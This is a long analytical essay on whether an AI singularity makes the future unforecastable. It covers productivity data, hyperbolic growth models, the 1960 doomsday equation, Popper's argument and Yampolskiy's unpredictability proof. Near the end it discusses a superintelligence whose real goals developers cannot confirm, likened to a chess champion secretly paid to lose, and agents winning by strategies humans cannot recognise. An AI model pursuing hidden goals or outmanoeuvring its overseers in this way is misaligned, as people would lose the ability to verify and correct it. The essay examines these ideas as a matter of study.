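By late 2026, AI had settled famous mathematical problems, was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories, and could do a good deal of expert office work. The economist Jason Furman had a staff of about 35 when he chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of that staff's work.

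The economic statistics show much less. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, finds that building and equipping data centers has raised US gross domestic product by only about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent together with the stock market boom. The 0.3 percent figure measures the effect of spending on data centers, not the usefulness of the AI, and it is small mainly because most of the equipment comes from abroad. More relevant here, Furman sees signs of productivity gains from AI that are "debatable and not large." Carollo and colleagues likewise find small effects on productivity so far. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and US productivity growth picked up mostly before the current AI tools arrived.

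Software is the best place to see where the gains from AI go, because programmers adopted it early and their tools record almost everything they do. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed developers through several generations of AI tools. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, the tools raised coding activity by up to 180 percent, but the number of projects rose by only 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. More apps reached the app stores, without a matching rise in downloads or reviews.

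Huxiu's *到处都是AI，到底生产力在哪儿* (2026), a Chinese account of the same research, gives a figure that helps explain this. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by an *elasticity of substitution*. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. For AI's coding output and the human work that follows it, such as review and distribution, the researchers estimated 0.25. A simple case shows how restrictive that is. Let *c* be the amount of code and *h* the amount of human work, start both at 1, and give them equal weight. The standard formula for this elasticity is then:

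output = (½*c*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the code doubles and the human work stays the same, output rises by 21 percent. Even with unlimited code, output rises by no more than 26 percent.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar bottleneck in different data. It used records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. AI agents, which carry out long tasks partly on their own, raised lines of code by 30 percent. The number of finished tasks and projects did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. Code reviews took longer, and more code came back for changes. The data end in March 2026, so they don't cover models that appeared later in the year.

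These findings support More, and Narayanan and Kapoor, on how quickly AI's abilities reach the economy. The mathematical results also fit More's account. He expected less resistance to advances of this kind, since a proof needs no customers or regulator and a computer can check it. The results fit Thorstad's account less well, because they came in areas that mathematicians had already searched for decades, though he could fairly answer that a burst of discoveries is not yet sustained growth over many orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that a technical breakthrough should not count against their thesis. That position is consistent, but it means that only evidence about adoption can test the thesis. A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Narayanan named one such test, saying he would significantly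 change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

The best evidence against a slowdown is the code that AI writes inside AI laboratories, since it goes directly into building the next AI. Research there also has bottlenecks, because researchers need experiments to test new ideas, and experiments require scarce chips. But a laboratory controls most of its research process and does not depend on the public downloading new software. AI research may therefore speed up more than results from ordinary software firms suggest.

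Furman told Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, that US productivity growth might rise from 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent, not to the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. Output per hour doubles in about 47 years at 1.5 percent, 28 years at 2.5 percent and seven years at 10 percent. He thinks perhaps a tenth of firms have learned to use AI well, while most have hardly started and some are temporarily less productive because they have hired people to work out what to do with it.

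Low productivity figures would also be expected early on if the bottlenecks were temporary. In the ten-hour job, automating the first hour makes the work only 11 percent faster. Automating the ninth hour, when two are left, doubles the speed, and automating the tenth removes the human limit. MIT Sloan reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks they found. If machines take over review and distribution as well as coding, the 26 percent ceiling disappears, because it depended on a fixed amount of human work. Bottlenecks can therefore delay a change and make it more abrupt, and a forecaster relying on economic statistics would get little warning.

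## Whether accelerating growth by itself shortens foresight

Ulam's sentence was about accelerating progress and did not mention thinking machines. Perhaps acceleration could make the future unpredictable even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. This seems plausible, since forecasts go out of date sooner when the world changes faster. But people call several kinds of growth "accelerating", and these affect forecasting in very different ways.

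### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Suppose an economy has size 1 now and size 2 in 20 years. At least three simple formulas fit, with *t* counted in years from now:

- *Linear growth*, 1 + *t*/20. The economy gains the same amount every year and reaches size 3 after 40 years.
- *Exponential growth*, 2^(*t*/20). The economy gains the same percentage every year, so every doubling takes 20 years. It reaches size 4 after 40 years.
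- *Hyperbolic growth*, 40/(40 − *t*). The percentage gained each year rises in proportion to the economy's size. The first doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 10, the next 5, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years.

The hyperbolic formula has no finite value at year 40. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and neither of the other formulas has one. Exponential growth eventually passes any number you choose, but its value is finite on every date. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh points out that many believers in a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, which involves no mathematical singularity.

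The difference is how much past growth speeds up later growth. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* discusses formulas in which the amount gained each year is proportional to *X*^φ, where *X* is the stock of knowledge. Growth is linear if φ is 0, exponential if it is 1 and hyperbolic if it is 2. With any φ above 1, *X* reaches infinity in a finite time, but this takes nearly 3,000 years if φ is 1.01 and growth starts at 3.5 percent a year.

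### Poles and essential singularities

The hyperbolic growth curve 40/(40 − *t*) goes to infinity at *t* = 40, but multiplying it by (40 − *t*) gives 40, which removes the singularity. A singularity that you can remove by multiplying by a whole-number power of the distance to it is called a *pole*. Near a pole the function is enormous, but someone who knows the formula can still calculate its value.

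No such multiplication removes an *essential singularity*, as Hossenfelder explained. Picard's theorem states that in any neighborhood of the point, however small, the function takes every complex value infinitely often, with at most one exception. For e^(1/*z*) near *z* = 0, the exception is zero. For any other value *w*, the equation e^(1/*z*) = *w* has the solutions *z* = 1/(ln *w* + 2π*ik*), one for almost every whole number *k*, and they approach zero as *k* grows. Knowing only that *z* is very close to zero therefore tells you almost nothing about the function's value.

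Time runs along a line, though, and some essential singularities behave simply on a line. As *t* falls to zero from above, e^(1/*t*) grows steadily without bound. The function sin(1/*t*)/*t* would be a better model of an unknowable future, because it swings ever faster and wider, passing through every real number infinitely often before *t* reaches zero. Even a forecaster with the correct formula would need to know the date ever more precisely as *t* approached zero.

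Nobody knows whether Ulam meant "essential singularity" in its technical sense. The formulas usually fitted to history go to infinity much as a pole does, although the fitted powers are rarely whole numbers. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette came closer to the erratic behavior of an essential singularity when they fitted population and economic data with curves that also oscillate faster and faster as a critical date approaches.

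### How far ahead a forecaster can see

Suppose, as an invented illustration, that a forecaster can see ahead only until the world has doubled in size. If the world doubles every 20 years, the forecaster can always see 20 years ahead, however large the world becomes.

If the world's size is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *T* is the date of the singularity, it doubles each time half the remaining time passes. The forecaster can then see 20 years ahead when *T* is 40 years away, but only six months ahead when *T* is one year away.

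Now suppose that foresight covers a fixed amount of change instead, equal to the size of the world at the start. The three formulas above then give these results:

| Growth | Foresight of one doubling: at the start, and 39 years later | Foresight of one fixed amount: at the start, and 39 years later |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20 years, 59 years | 20 years, 20 years |
| Exponential | 20 years, 20 years | 20 years, 6.6 years |
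| Hyperbolic | 20 years, 6 months | 20 years, 9 days |

So whether exponential growth shortens foresight depends on how one measures change. Walsh similarly points out that exponential growth in intelligence is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as one step.

Whether to measure growth in percentages or in absolute amounts depends on the question. A million new residents transform a town of 50,000 but make much less difference to a city of 20 million, so someone forecasting city life should probably think in percentages. Someone forecasting when a lake will be too polluted to drink from should think in tons, because the lake stays the same size. Von Neumann's 1955 argument was also about absolute amounts, since he was worried about growth on an earth of fixed size.

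The assumption that foresight ends after a set amount of growth is also doubtful. Anyone who trusted Moore's law in 1971 would have been roughly right about the number of transistors on a chip for decades, through many doublings. But they could not have used it to predict what people would do with the chips.

### Chaos and the pace of events

Chaos theory gives a less arbitrary limit on foresight. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, a small error in measuring the present grows roughly exponentially. If the initial error is *e* and it grows at a rate λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, the error after a time *t* is about *e* × exp(λ*t*). A forecaster who can tolerate an error of up to *E* can therefore see ahead for about

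(1/λ) × ln(*E*/*e*).

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of the data's accuracy, so even large improvements in accuracy extend it modestly. Suppose errors double every two days and the initial error is 1 percent of what the forecaster can tolerate. The forecast is then useful for about 13 days. Measurements ten times as accurate add less than a week. Doubling the horizon requires measurements 100 times as accurate, and tripling it requires measurements 10,000 times as accurate.

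This formula includes the system's pace but not its size. If everything in a society happened twice as fast, λ would double and the horizon would halve in calendar time. If the society grew larger but events kept the same pace, the horizon would not change. This supports the worry about acceleration, provided that the pace of events rises.

Under hyperbolic growth, forecasting errors might rise without limit as the world approaches *T*, the date at which its size would become infinite. Suppose that errors grow in proportion to the size of the world, and that the initial error is 1 percent of the largest tolerable one. A forecaster can then predict the first 99 percent of the time left before *T*. Data 100 times better would raise that to 99.99 percent, but no improvement in the data would extend the forecast all the way to *T*. Under this assumption, acceleration alone would limit how far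 ahead anyone could forecast.

Economies can behave chaotically in models. Sandberg describes one by Kay Hamacher in which suppliers respond to a price and their response changes the price. For example, farmers who plant a lot of wheat after a year of high prices cause a glut and then plant too little. Depending on the supply and demand curves, the price may settle, repeat a cycle or become chaotic. Hamacher found that a prediction horizon became more likely as he adjusted the model to imitate products replacing one another. The model describes an abstract market, though, and it's unclear what λ would be for a real society.

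Chaos also limits some forecasts much more than others. Errors in a weather forecast stop growing once the forecast is no better than a guess based on past weather, but that guess is still useful. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Chicago on a particular day next January, but people there can count on needing winter coats.

### The doomsday equation

Whether acceleration shortens foresight therefore depends partly on whether history follows a hyperbolic curve. The most famous claim that it does is in *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a paper in the journal Science. *Doomsday* fits world population with a formula that goes to infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026.

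Biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population's growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they compete for food, and then their numbers level off. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people differ because they can communicate. A larger population can cooperate better against nature, so its growth rate might rise with its size. They assumed that the rate is proportional to *N*^(1/*k*), where *N* is the number of people, and derived

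*N* = *K*/(*T* − *t*)^*k*.

They then chose the values of *K*, *k* and *T* that best matched 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. *k* was 0.990, so close to 1 that the population doubles in about half the time left before *T*. *K* was 179 billion, the population the formula gives for one year before *T*. *T* was 2026.87, or mid-November 2026. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent.

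The exact day was a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that the date was von Foerster's birthday and that von Foerster's paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way.

Von Foerster and colleagues meant the fit seriously, however. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his time, could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. But when they ran it backward to find the first human, they got a date about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They accepted that their assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back, so the formula could not be extended indefinitely into the past.

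The formula's forecasts failed slowly. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it remained fairly accurate until around 1993, and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994. But world population growth had already peaked, at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, and has since fallen by half. Shendruk (2026) reports in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the formula implied a doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

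The delay arose because the formula required growth of only about 1.7 percent in 1968, below the actual rate, so the real population was pulling ahead of the curve. The required rate then rose to 3 percent by 1994 while the actual rate fell, and eventually the curve overtook the population. Someone who checked only the totals would have seen nothing wrong for about 25 years after growth had stopped accelerating.

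A month before the supposed doomsday, the formula gave a world population of about 2 trillion. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) put the actual population at about 8.3 billion.

Cohen attributes this to people choosing to have fewer children. The formula didn't allow for that, but elsewhere in the paper von Foerster and colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat," a thermostat for population that would hold families to slightly more than two children. They thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to set up. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues from this discussion that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday and expected some kind of limit to keep population in check.

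World population did not become harder to predict as November 13, 2026 approached. It was growing more slowly and steadily than in 1960, and it barely changed between November 12 and November 13.

### Whether the world economy is accelerating

Economic output may be a better measure of technological change than population. David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, used estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019 in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). The early estimates are very rough. The first, $1.6 billion, comes from multiplying 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year.

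In the core of Roodman's model, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power 0.55. Each time the economy doubles, its growth rate therefore rises by about 46 percent, and the next doubling takes about a third less time. Roodman added random shocks to represent events such as plagues and lucky inventions. He hoped this randomness would make infinite output avoidable, but when the model starts from 2019, the chance of never reaching it is only about 1 in 10⁶⁹. The median date for reaching it is 2047, give or take 16 years.

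That tiny chance depends on the model being correct, and the model fits some periods badly. Growth was faster than the model predicts during the industrial revolution and has been slower in recent decades. The date also depends on what is measured. The median moved to 2175 when Roodman fitted the same model to population, and to before 6600 BCE when he fitted it to income per person.

He had a theoretical reason to take acceleration seriously, which *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) explains with a small example. An economy starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling the labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, because everyone can use the same idea at once. Output is now 4, so people can invest four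 times as much. In the next generation all four inputs triple, from two units to six, and output rises ninefold to 36.

Economists usually avoid this explosion by assuming that technology improves at a steady rate whatever the economy does. That assumption matches the past two centuries in rich countries quite well, but Roodman argues that it builds steady growth into the model without explaining it.

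According to Sandberg, Hanson found that three eras of exponential growth fit world output well: hunting, when output doubled every 224,000 years; farming, when it doubled every 909 years; and industry, when it doubled every 6.3 years. The last figure looks too short, since output in Roodman's data took 19 years to double after 2000. If growth is roughly constant within each era and jumps between eras, a foresight horizon tied to doublings would shrink mainly when a new era begins.

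The farming era tests the idea that foresight lasts for one doubling of the economy. Someone in the year 500 who expected most people to be working the land in 1400 would have been right, but nobody in 500 could have foreseen the Black Death or who would be king of France. If that is typical, faster growth mainly shortens foresight about how people live and work, which used to extend centuries ahead. Foresight about politics was already short when the economy barely grew.

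In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that a new acceleration had begun. He argued that cheap computing alone cannot cause one, because people also need things it can't supply, such as food. The effect on growth depends on how easily information can replace other inputs, such as labor and materials. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, better computers eventually make almost no difference to growth, but if it is above 1, growth accelerates. In the earlier formula for code and human work, for example, an elasticity of 1.25 would remove the cap on output, and doubling the code would raise output by 43 percent.

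Nordhaus also considered whether consumers might speed up growth by spending more of their money on the products that improve fastest. US data from 1929 to 2012 suggested the opposite, since goods whose prices fell relative to others tended to take a smaller share of spending.

He then compared six economic trends with what his model implies if a singularity is near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes the results:

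| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Owners of capital receive nearly all income | Their share was rising, but would take about a century |
| Capital becomes very cheap | Outside computing, its cost was falling slowly |
| Capital grows relative to output | It was slowly shrinking |
| Information makes up most capital | Its share was rising, but would take over a century |
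| Wages grow faster | Their growth was slowing |

Hanson wrote in *Failed Singularity Model* that the evidence contradicted four of the six predictions. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was "not near." His data predate today's AI, so they can't show what it will do, but Furman's finding of small productivity gains in late 2026 is so far consistent with Nordhaus's conclusion.

Roodman and Nordhaus disagree less than their headline findings suggest. Roodman's twelve thousand years of data are a reason not to assume that growth will stay steady forever, but Nordhaus's few decades of data are better evidence about whether it is speeding up now. One participant in the forum discussion suggested combining the two, arguing that the recent slowdown should push Roodman's projected date back by at least 20 to 40 years because periods of slow growth tend to persist, which Roodman's model does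 not account for.

Nordhaus's tests also count against the idea that acceleration must make the future unpredictable. In his model, economists could watch capital's share of income climb for decades before growth became extreme, which would make this kind of economic singularity unusually easy to foresee.

### What it means when a formula goes to infinity

A growth formula that reaches infinity at a finite date must stop applying before then, but that doesn't mean the world will become unknowable. Population growth fell below von Foerster's curve because people had smaller families, and demographers can count and study family size.

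Some economists reject any growth model that reaches infinity. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen ruled out values of φ above 1 on the grounds that nobody can acquire infinite knowledge in a finite time. Sandberg replies that a model can describe the present well without holding forever. Newton's law of gravity gives an infinite force between two point masses at zero distance, but engineers still use it to plan the paths of spacecraft.

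Roodman noted that his own model leaves out several things that would matter as growth became extreme. It treats the effects of new ideas as immediate, although ideas take time to spread. It also omits changes in how much people save and invest as circumstances change, and the energy and natural resources that production needs. When he added exhaustible resources, a simulated economy took off as before, used them up and collapsed almost at once. The history leading up to an explosion can therefore look much like the history leading up to a crash. Roodman concluded that the long-run path of humanity is probably less stable than the steady growth of the past two centuries suggests. That is a reason for wider margins of error, which supports the difficulty claim, but he still thought AI was the most likely cause of another explosion.

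Small differences between formulas can also decide whether there is a singularity. Sandberg gives two examples from Hans Moravec in which a quantity *X* starts at 1 and has a growth rate of either 1 + ln *X* or 1 + (ln *X*)². While *X* grows from 1 to 2.7, the two rates never differ by more than about 21 percent, so someone with rough data from that period would struggle to tell them apart. Yet under the second formula *X* reaches infinity after 1.57 units of time, while under the first it has only reached about 45 by then.

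A forecaster who knew the right growth curve would still know only how large the economy or the population will be. Sandberg doubts that historical growth data can confirm or refute a prediction horizon, because the data measure how fast the world changed, not how well anyone foresaw the changes.

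## Whether a weaker mind can predict a stronger one, or knowledge not yet found

Growth curves leave out what people will discover, and one discovery can change history more than another doubling of output. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1957 that nobody can foresee a discovery without having already made it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in 2019 that nobody can foresee all the decisions of a smarter mind without being equally smart. Both relied on logic rather than data, and both assumed that predicting a discovery or a decision means coming up with it yourself. If their arguments ruled out every useful forecast, the future would be impossible to predict whatever AI turned out to be like.

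### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

Popper gave his argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. By "historicism" he meant the belief that social scientists should aim to predict history, and can do it by finding the laws or trends behind it. His best-known target was Marxism. Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*, quotes the preface, which has five steps:

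1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no theory of history can make predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore historicism has the wrong aim, and it collapses.

Popper considered step 2 decisive. His short reason for it was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, whom Masrani also quotes, illustrated this with a Stone Age conversation. One person predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years, and a friend asks what a wheel is. The forecaster answers by describing the rim, the spokes and the hub. That description is itself the invention of the wheel, so nobody can invent it later as predicted.

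Forecasts do fail in the way Popper described. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what farmers would later learn about producing food. A forecast can also give people the knowledge to prevent what it predicts. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn where he thought their system was weak, and change it to avoid the revolution he predicted.

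Popper admitted that his short reason was not a logical proof, but he said he also had a proof. He credited its technique to Alan Turing, who had passed it on to him around 1950. Takács finds the argument in two papers Popper published in 1950, which drew on the work of the logician Kurt Gödel. The proof covers any scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine," according to the preface as quoted in naimisha_forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* Popper concluded that no such predictor can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

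Predicting oneself is a special problem. Suppose a machine forecasts every morning whether it will print "yes" or "no" at noon, then always prints the opposite. It can never forecast its own output correctly, but an engineer who knows how it works can do so by reading the machine's forecast and reversing it. Popper's proof is more general, but it is also about a predictor and its own results.

Popper extended the conclusion from single predictors to societies, arguing that no society can scientifically predict what it will later know, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. An outsider might still be able to predict it. Anyone who already knew about Neptune in 1700 could have predicted that astronomers with better telescopes would find it. In the same way, a superintelligence might foresee what human scientists would have discovered next. But if Popper was right,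 it could not foresee all of its own discoveries, so it would have a prediction horizon too.

The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith reviewed *The Open Universe*, the book that contains Popper's full proof, in the London Review of Books. He accepted that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty, but he thought Popper was too ready to call problems insoluble. Popper had written that the origin of life was beyond scientific understanding "at present, and perhaps for ever," while Maynard Smith hoped to live to see the answer. Popper did say "perhaps," but his own argument implies that he was in a poor position to guess what science would never discover.

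### What Popper's argument leaves open

Popper did not think his argument ruled out every social prediction. He wrote that economists could still test their theories by predicting what would happen under stated conditions. The argument applied to historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge might influence them.

With that restriction, step 3 is too broad. People may be able to predict the effects of an influence in outline even when nobody can predict the influence in detail. A patent office can estimate how many applications it will receive next year and hire enough examiners without knowing what most of the inventions will be. Its estimate is a forecast about the growth of knowledge, and it doesn't require anyone to invent anything early.

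Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper made step 2 true by definition. If "future knowledge" means things that people will know later and don't know now, then nobody knows them now. Similarly, a professor could tell a class that they can't know the right answers to questions they don't know the answers to, but this wouldn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The objection is logically fair but helps a forecaster little, since the article also says we should expect things nobody knows today to influence history. Its more useful objection is that being unable to know every important development doesn't rule out knowing some of them.

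A 1959 review in Partisan Review raised a different objection to the argument, that a discovery changes history only once a society accepts it. Acceptance depends on the society's needs and abilities, which observers can see in advance and project forward. This resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow adoption of AI, and it has a similar weakness, because an army that develops a new weapon does not need the rest of society to accept it.

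A more recent dispute is about whether AI can be forecast. Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that predicting the arrival of dangerous AI is harder than predicting the climate in 2100 but is the same kind of problem. Masrani disagreed, arguing that climate scientists use physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, while forecasters of superintelligence use trends, which can stop. The distinction comes from Popper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that long-range forecasts like those of eclipses work only for systems that are isolated, stationary and repetitive, and that modern society is none of these.

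But the climate in 2100 also depends on how much carbon people emit, which depends partly on whether someone invents cheaper batteries. Climate scientists therefore make separate forecasts for different paths of emissions. AI forecasters can do the same, as Hanson did when he described a world that begins with uploads. They have much less well-tested theory to rely on, so Masrani is right that the two kinds of forecast differ greatly, but part of that difference is one of degree, as Daniel said.

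In a later post, *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, Masrani corrects people who use Popper to dismiss every forecast about human beings. He takes two examples from Javier Milei, the economist who became Argentina's president in 2023. Milei had forecast that if the government lifted its currency controls without a surge of public confidence, inflation would be about 150 percent or 450 percent, depending on how far demand for money fell. Masrani considers this forecast legitimate because people can check whether the conditions came about and what followed. Milei also expects an economic singularity but gives no date, and Masrani counts that as the kind of prediction Popper ruled out. The missing date makes the forecast hard to test, but it doesn't explain why the forecast must fail, and adding a date would not make the underlying discoveries any easier to foresee.

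Popper's argument applies to every period, which is its most important feature for the question of superintelligence. People in 1500 couldn't know what people in 1600 would discover, and whoever is making discoveries in 2100 won't know what will be discovered later. If machines speed up discovery, a century's findings may arrive in a decade, and forecasts that depend on them will go out of date sooner. This supports the difficulty claim, but showing that there is a horizon at superintelligence in particular would require a premise about intelligence.

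### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers such an argument. He set out to prove that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to reach its goals, even if they know the goals. The proof is four sentences long:

- Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
- Then the person can make the same decisions.
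- So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
- But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The contradiction appears only if the person can predict all or nearly all of the decisions. A patient with strep throat may correctly predict that the doctor will prescribe an antibiotic without being as good a doctor. Anyone could also predict a superintelligence's answer to two plus two.

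Forecasters also fail to make complete and exact predictions about people no smarter than themselves. Suppose a woman knows her husband well enough to guess his choices correctly nine times out of ten, and her errors are independent. She has only about a 1.5 percent chance of guessing forty choices in a row correctly, but her guesses are still useful every day.

Yampolskiy accepts this limit on his result. He writes that unpredictability does not rule out "better-than-random statistical analysis" but restricts how well it can do, especially with superintelligence in unfamiliar situations. The world after superintelligence would then be predictable to some degree by Michael Nielsen's definition, which requires only grounds for giving outcomes unequal probabilities. Yampolskiy himself predicts that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same intermediate goals, and ultimately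 on a single drive to become as intelligent as possible. He concludes that completely safe AI is impossible, but that people can make AI safer because they can predict some things about the systems they design.

He also cites two general limits from computer science. Rice's theorem implies that no single method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever produce a certain output. Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is that the only way to find out what some programs will do is to run them. Neither limit has much to do with how smart the program is. Very simple programs can be irreducible, and a superintelligence could not get around Rice's theorem either. Even with Rice's theorem, people can still work out what many particular programs will do, such as one that prints "hello" and stops.

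Yampolskiy describes work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to simple rules about their neighbors. Some of these automata are irreducible, so nobody can work out a cell's later state without running the steps in between. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks and ignored some of the detail inside each block. In some cases the blocks followed a simpler rule, which made it possible to predict the large-scale pattern. The result shows that a system's large-scale behavior can be predictable even when its details aren't, though it doesn't show that a civilization follows a simple rule of that kind.

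Yampolskiy also suggests, less convincingly, that an agent's unpredictability is roughly proportional to the difference in intelligence between the agent and its observer. He proposes measuring unpredictability by surprise, or how much seeing an action changes the observer's beliefs. But a chess program that picks its moves at random is less intelligent than any human player, and its moves are more surprising than a champion's. Yampolskiy himself notes that an AI less competent than people may be unpredictable because it searches among options that people find hard to handle.

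### What a chess rating predicts

Yudkowsky had used the reasoning behind Yampolskiy's proof eleven years earlier, in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), a LessWrong post. He pointed out that anyone who could predict exactly where a stronger chess player would move could play just as well by making those moves. But he thought the outcomes of the stronger player's games could still be predicted. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he described a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes."

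Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, later called this state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*. When people consider a sufficiently intelligent agent, they become less confident about its exact actions and "more confident of the final outcome." The term is named after Vinge, but Arbital presented the idea as a rejection of his strongest claim, that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

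The Elo system, which chess organizations use to rate players, puts numbers on the outcome. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

| Rating advantage | Stronger player's expected score | Points the weaker player can expect from 100 games |
|---|---|---|
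| 0 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 24 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 9 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 1 |

A spectator who knows only the two ratings can therefore predict the result well when the gap is 800 points, but hardly at all when the players are equal. If the spectator is about as good as the weaker player, though, a large gap usually makes the stronger player's moves harder to guess.

The formula does not cover individual moves, and predicting them depends on more than strength. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), by Reid McIlroy-Young, Siddhartha Sen and colleagues, describes Maia, a program trained on games between human players. Maia chose the same move as the human in roughly half of all positions. Stockfish, a program much stronger than any human, matched people less often because it looks for the best move and people often play something else. Predicting a player well requires knowledge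 of that player's habits, not just greater intelligence. People might therefore learn to predict a stronger mind from a long record of its behavior, but they would have no such record before the mind existed.

A stronger player's moves can also be easier to predict. If a spectator knows a position's only winning move from a book, they can be more confident that a champion will play it than that a beginner will. So greater strength makes moves harder to predict only when the observer can't tell which ones are good.

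A variation on the example shows why confidence in the result can't come from guesses about the moves. Suppose a beginner assigns a probability to each of a champion's possible moves, and the probabilities are accurate on average, so that moves rated at 20 percent happen 20 percent of the time. Now replace the champion with a machine that picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The beginner's guesses will be as accurate as before, but the machine will play badly and lose to any decent player. The beginner expected the champion to win because the champion picks moves for a reason, even when the beginner can't see it.

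The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, were in a similar position. They knew it would try to win, but not what it would play on each turn. Arbital generalizes this as *Vinge's Principle*, which implies that whoever designs a smarter agent has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the agent will do.

### Which conditions hold for a superintelligence

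A spectator can predict that the stronger chess player will win only if the spectator knows what the player is trying to do, the rules are fixed, and the gap in skill is known from past games. It is doubtful how far these conditions hold for a superintelligence.

If someone has secretly paid the champion to lose, a spectator who doesn't know this will confidently predict the wrong result, and the champion's skill will make the loss more certain and less suspicious. Likewise, someone who is wrong about a superintelligence's goals can infer little about the outcome from its skill at reaching them. Developers choose what to train an AI system to do, but they can't yet reliably confirm what the system has come to pursue. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff have suggested that people could predict the consequences of running a smarter agent by inspecting its design. This was possible for Deep Blue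 because its programmers had written the goal into it. It is much harder with a modern neural network, whose behavior comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training.

Some inferences are possible without knowing the goal. In an example from Arbital, people find a giant alien machine. They might guess from its metal pipes that its makers needed something hard that would keep its shape, and from its superconducting cables that it moves electrical energy efficiently, without knowing what any of this is for. Instrumental convergence relies on the same idea. But it only helps predict the means, and people living near the machine would mostly want to know its purpose.

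In chess, everyone knows all the rules, so even a champion can't make a move the opponent didn't know was possible. The laws of physics are also fixed, but people know them incompletely, and they know the human mind even less well. Arbital uses the term *strong cognitive uncontainability* for an agent that can win with options people could not invent and would not recognize as successful strategies even if they saw them beforehand. One argument for expecting this is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth could do, although both had the same kind of brain.

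Not knowing the rules affects some forecasts more than others. A tenth-century castle commander, told that an army from a thousand years later was coming to take his castle, could have predicted defeat without imagining aircraft. But he could not have said what else that army could or could not do. People can be more definite about subjects they know well. Arbital gives the example of chemistry, whose rules people know well enough to expect that no agent, however smart, could make gold from lead using ordinary reagents.

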